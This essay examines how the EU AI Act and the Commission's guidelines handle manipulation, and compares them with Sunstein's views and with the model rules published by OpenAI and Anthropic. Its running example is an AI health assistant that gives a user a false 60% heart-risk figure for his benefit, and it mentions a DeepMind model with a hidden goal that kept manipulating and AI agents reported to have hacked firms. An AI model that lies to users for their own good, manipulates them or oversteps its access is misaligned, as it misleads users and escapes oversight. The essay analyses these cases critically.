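As an example of lawful beneficial manipulation, the European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers this temporary, unavoidable and "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health", so it concludes that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm. The example comes under a heading about manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause such harm. The Commission is therefore explaining why the ban does not apply, without claiming that the benefit turns subliminal influence into ordinary help.

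In another of the guidelines' examples, a company builds a chatbot to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, which can reasonably be expected to give someone a heart attack. The ban applies even if the company never intended this, unless it took proper steps to prevent it. Good intentions therefore do not excuse a company that manipulates its users, although the ban may not apply if the results are good.

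The AI Act avoids one of the benefit test's two mistakes, which is treating honest influence as manipulation because it causes harm. An AI adviser that carefully explained a pension plan but misread the fees would probably not break the ban, even if workers lost money, because an honest mistake is not normally one of the banned techniques. The Act does not avoid the other mistake, since Article 5 allows a lie that helps people just as it allows an honest explanation.

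The Commission distinguishes lawful persuasion from manipulation mostly by method. Persuasion is open, gives people accurate information and leaves them able to assess it. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits biases, although the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. The guidelines add that manipulation "often aims at benefitting the manipulator", while persuasion serves both sides. This is true of many cases, but it would be a poor test, because a regulator who relied on it might class the false 60% figure as persuasion on the grounds that the man gained by it.

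Consent can also make a technique lawful. The Commission says that a language app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and people freely agree. Under the exception for medical treatment, doctors may use such techniques to treat a mental illness or in physical rehabilitation if they follow the law and medical standards, which includes getting explicit consent. But the Commission does not mention consent in the stop-smoking example. A company with a lifestyle app could therefore avoid the ban without asking its users, as long as the app was unlikely to do significant harm, though data protection or consumer law might still require it to ask.

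### What had changed by December 2026?

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* says these bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and notes that the Commission's guidelines, published two days later, are not binding. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force in July 2026. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed some of the Act's other requirements but did not roll back anything already in force, and it added two bans to Article 5.

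One of the new bans covers AI systems that make sexual images of children. The other covers systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The quoted wording does not require significant harm, perhaps because a fake nude is much easier to define than manipulation. Jarovsky gives 2 December 2026 as the start date, while EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) gives 1 December. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the new bans, which supplement the 2025 guidelines.

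Breaking any Article 5 ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller firms face lower limits. Enforcement has barely begun. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers a test unrelated to manipulation. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices. No regulator seems to have publicly brought a case under the two manipulation bans, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a helpful lie.

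### Would tighter definitions help?

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed definitions for the draft Act's vaguest terms while the European Parliament was still amending it. Under its definition, a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. The Commission's guidelines later took a very similar approach. This definition covers much more than images that flash by too quickly to see. If a delivery app's AI put the salads first, most customers would see them without realising how the order affected their choice, so the app might well be using a subliminal technique. With a definition this broad, harmless nudges remain lawful largely because of the Act's harm condition.

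Their definition of deception has a different problem, which is that it includes a benefit test. It covers an AI system that intentionally creates a false impression to distort what people think, want or do, but only "in a manner likely to cause that user or others significant harm". If the 60% figure is likely to do people good, it is not deceptive under this definition. The Commission's approach is better because a regulator can call the figure deceptive and then consider separately whether it does harm.

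Franklin and colleagues also define an informed decision as one that involves comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence and no manipulation. Including "no manipulation" makes the definition circular, because the Act uses the idea of an informed decision to identify the manipulation it bans.

Their most useful proposal is to cover people's preferences as well as their behaviour. An AI system could change what someone wants now and affect what they do only years later. The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist might not lead him to make any harmful decision at the time. The Commission mentions effects on people's opinions and beliefs, but the ban still requires a distorted decision and significant harm, which would be hard to trace back to the system years later.

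Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, raises a related worry about chatbots that can recognise a user's emotional state and reflect it back, which helps to form a bond. If the user is depressed, this mirroring can reinforce the depression over weeks or months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time but doubts that it will prevent this kind. Telling people that they are talking to an AI system may not protect them either, since they can still become attached to it, and Krook cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust.

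The Commission says that regulators should consider cumulative effects, so proving the harm may be a bigger obstacle than the wording of the law. Someone might leave every conversation feeling understood and still be much worse off after six months. Banning mirroring would not be a good solution, because therapists also reflect people's feelings back to them, often with good results. A rule about method would have to separate a chatbot that helps someone examine a gloomy thought from one that just agrees with it.

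### Could people have a right not to be manipulated?

Sunstein has proposed a right not to be manipulated. He says liars and deceivers are often thieves who take people's money, time, votes or sympathy without their consent, and he thinks manipulators can be thieves too. One of his examples is a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. The moral right would protect people against governments as well as companies. He is more cautious about a general legal right, which could be vague and cover far too much, so he would start by banning particular practices.

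Sunstein reconciles this right with his support for nudges by defining manipulation as trickery that does not respect people's capacity to reflect and choose. A reminder, a calorie label or a default that an employer announces does not trick anybody, so these nudges do not violate the right. This argument is convincing for reminders and labels, but less so for one-sided framing, such as the surgeon's "90% survive". Sunstein could reply that such framing is manipulative and that supporting nudges in general does not commit him to defending it.

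The health assistant tricks the man but takes nothing from him, so a law against manipulation as theft would not apply. It still seems to violate the moral right, but Sunstein allows that a doctor might be justified in manipulating a patient to reduce a serious health risk, so the right could have exceptions in emergencies.

Sunstein says he does not know whether his mother was wrong to tell his father a kind lie. After his father had hospital tests, she told him that the doctors had found nothing serious. She then told Sunstein that his father had an untreatable brain tumour and about a year to live, and that neither she nor Sunstein was going to tell him.

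### What do AI developers tell their models?

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. It does not limit this promise to harmful manipulation. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, it also promises people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information".

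Giving the user the 60% figure clearly breaks that second promise. A person's risk of heart disease is safety-critical information, and a number 12 times too high is not trustworthy, whatever the doctor finds the next morning. By default, the Model Spec also prohibits misleading users, whether through false statements or by omitting important context. A white lie told for the user's benefit therefore goes against the default too.

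The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 explicitly says that Claude should not tell white lies, although many people think they are harmless. It also says that Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases, and that it should care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or dishonest. The constitution therefore rules out the 60% figure as well.

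Nudges that exploit a bias without lying are harder to judge. Suppose the assistant gives the correct figure of 5%, then describes in detail a man of the same age who ignored the same symptom and died on the stairs. The story is true, but it could make a 5% risk feel like 60%. Anthropic's constitution allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant. The story is relevant, since it shows what could happen, but if the assistant chose it because vivid stories make people overestimate risks, the assistant is exploiting a bias. The story may also break OpenAI's promise not to undermine autonomy, but that promise is too general to settle the case. Under the AI Act, the story would be lawful unless it was likely to cause significant harm.

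Developers can be stricter than the law because an assistant can usually give the user a good reason to act without lying. It could tell the man that his risk is about 1 in 20, that a doctor can check it, and that waiting could be dangerous if he is that one. Under the strict rule, some people would still stay at home after hearing this, and one of them might die. But a company that permitted the exaggeration would have to rely on its model to identify when a lie would help, across millions of conversations. Users who learned of the policy would also have reason to doubt the next serious warning.

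These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always follow them. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a model with a hidden goal still produced some manipulative cues after the researchers told it not to deceive anyone.

### Should the law wait for significant harm?

The best practical argument for a harm threshold is that it gives companies more certainty. Philosophers disagree about whether an ordinary pension default is manipulation, and a company that could be fined 7% of its turnover needs a clearer test. Injuries and lost savings are easier to show in court than a failure to respect someone's reasoning. The European Commission says regulators should read the Article 5 bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

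A threshold also allows useful products that a ban on every hidden influence could make illegal. The Commission mentions security training that sends employees fake phishing messages. These exploit biases without the employees' knowledge, and they would teach little if everybody knew which messages were fake. It also mentions a music service that infers its users' moods and avoids playing them too many depressing songs.

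But the harm threshold is less certain than it seems, because the Act does not define "significant harm" and the Commission admits that psychological harm is hard to measure and requires case-by-case assessment. A company must also predict how its system will affect all its users, including people it knows nothing about. The company may find it easier to check whether its assistant states risks correctly.

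The threshold can also miss harm that is small for each person but large in total. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says the effects on individuals must always be significant. If an AI system tricked 10 million people out of €5 each, it would take €50 million, but the ban probably wouldn't apply because losing €5 would significantly harm hardly anyone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not use benefit to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. The ethicists it mentions count a person's loss of control as a harm in itself. If a court took that view, all manipulation would do some harm, and the only dispute would be whether the harm was significant. The Commission instead treats the loss of control as part of the distortion condition and also looks for physical, psychological, financial or economic harm.

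EU consumer law shows that a rule about method doesn't need a threshold of significant harm. It bans misleading practices likely to lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. Even accurate information can be misleading because of how a business presents it. If a private clinic ran the health assistant and used the 60% figure to sell check-ups, it could be breaking this law even though one check-up found a blocked artery.

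A similar division could work for AI. Lawmakers could keep the harm threshold for the €35 million fines and let regulators order companies to correct deception that does less harm or none. Under such an order, the health assistant would have to tell people that their risk was 5%. It could still explain why a 5% risk of serious heart disease is worth a morning at the doctor's.
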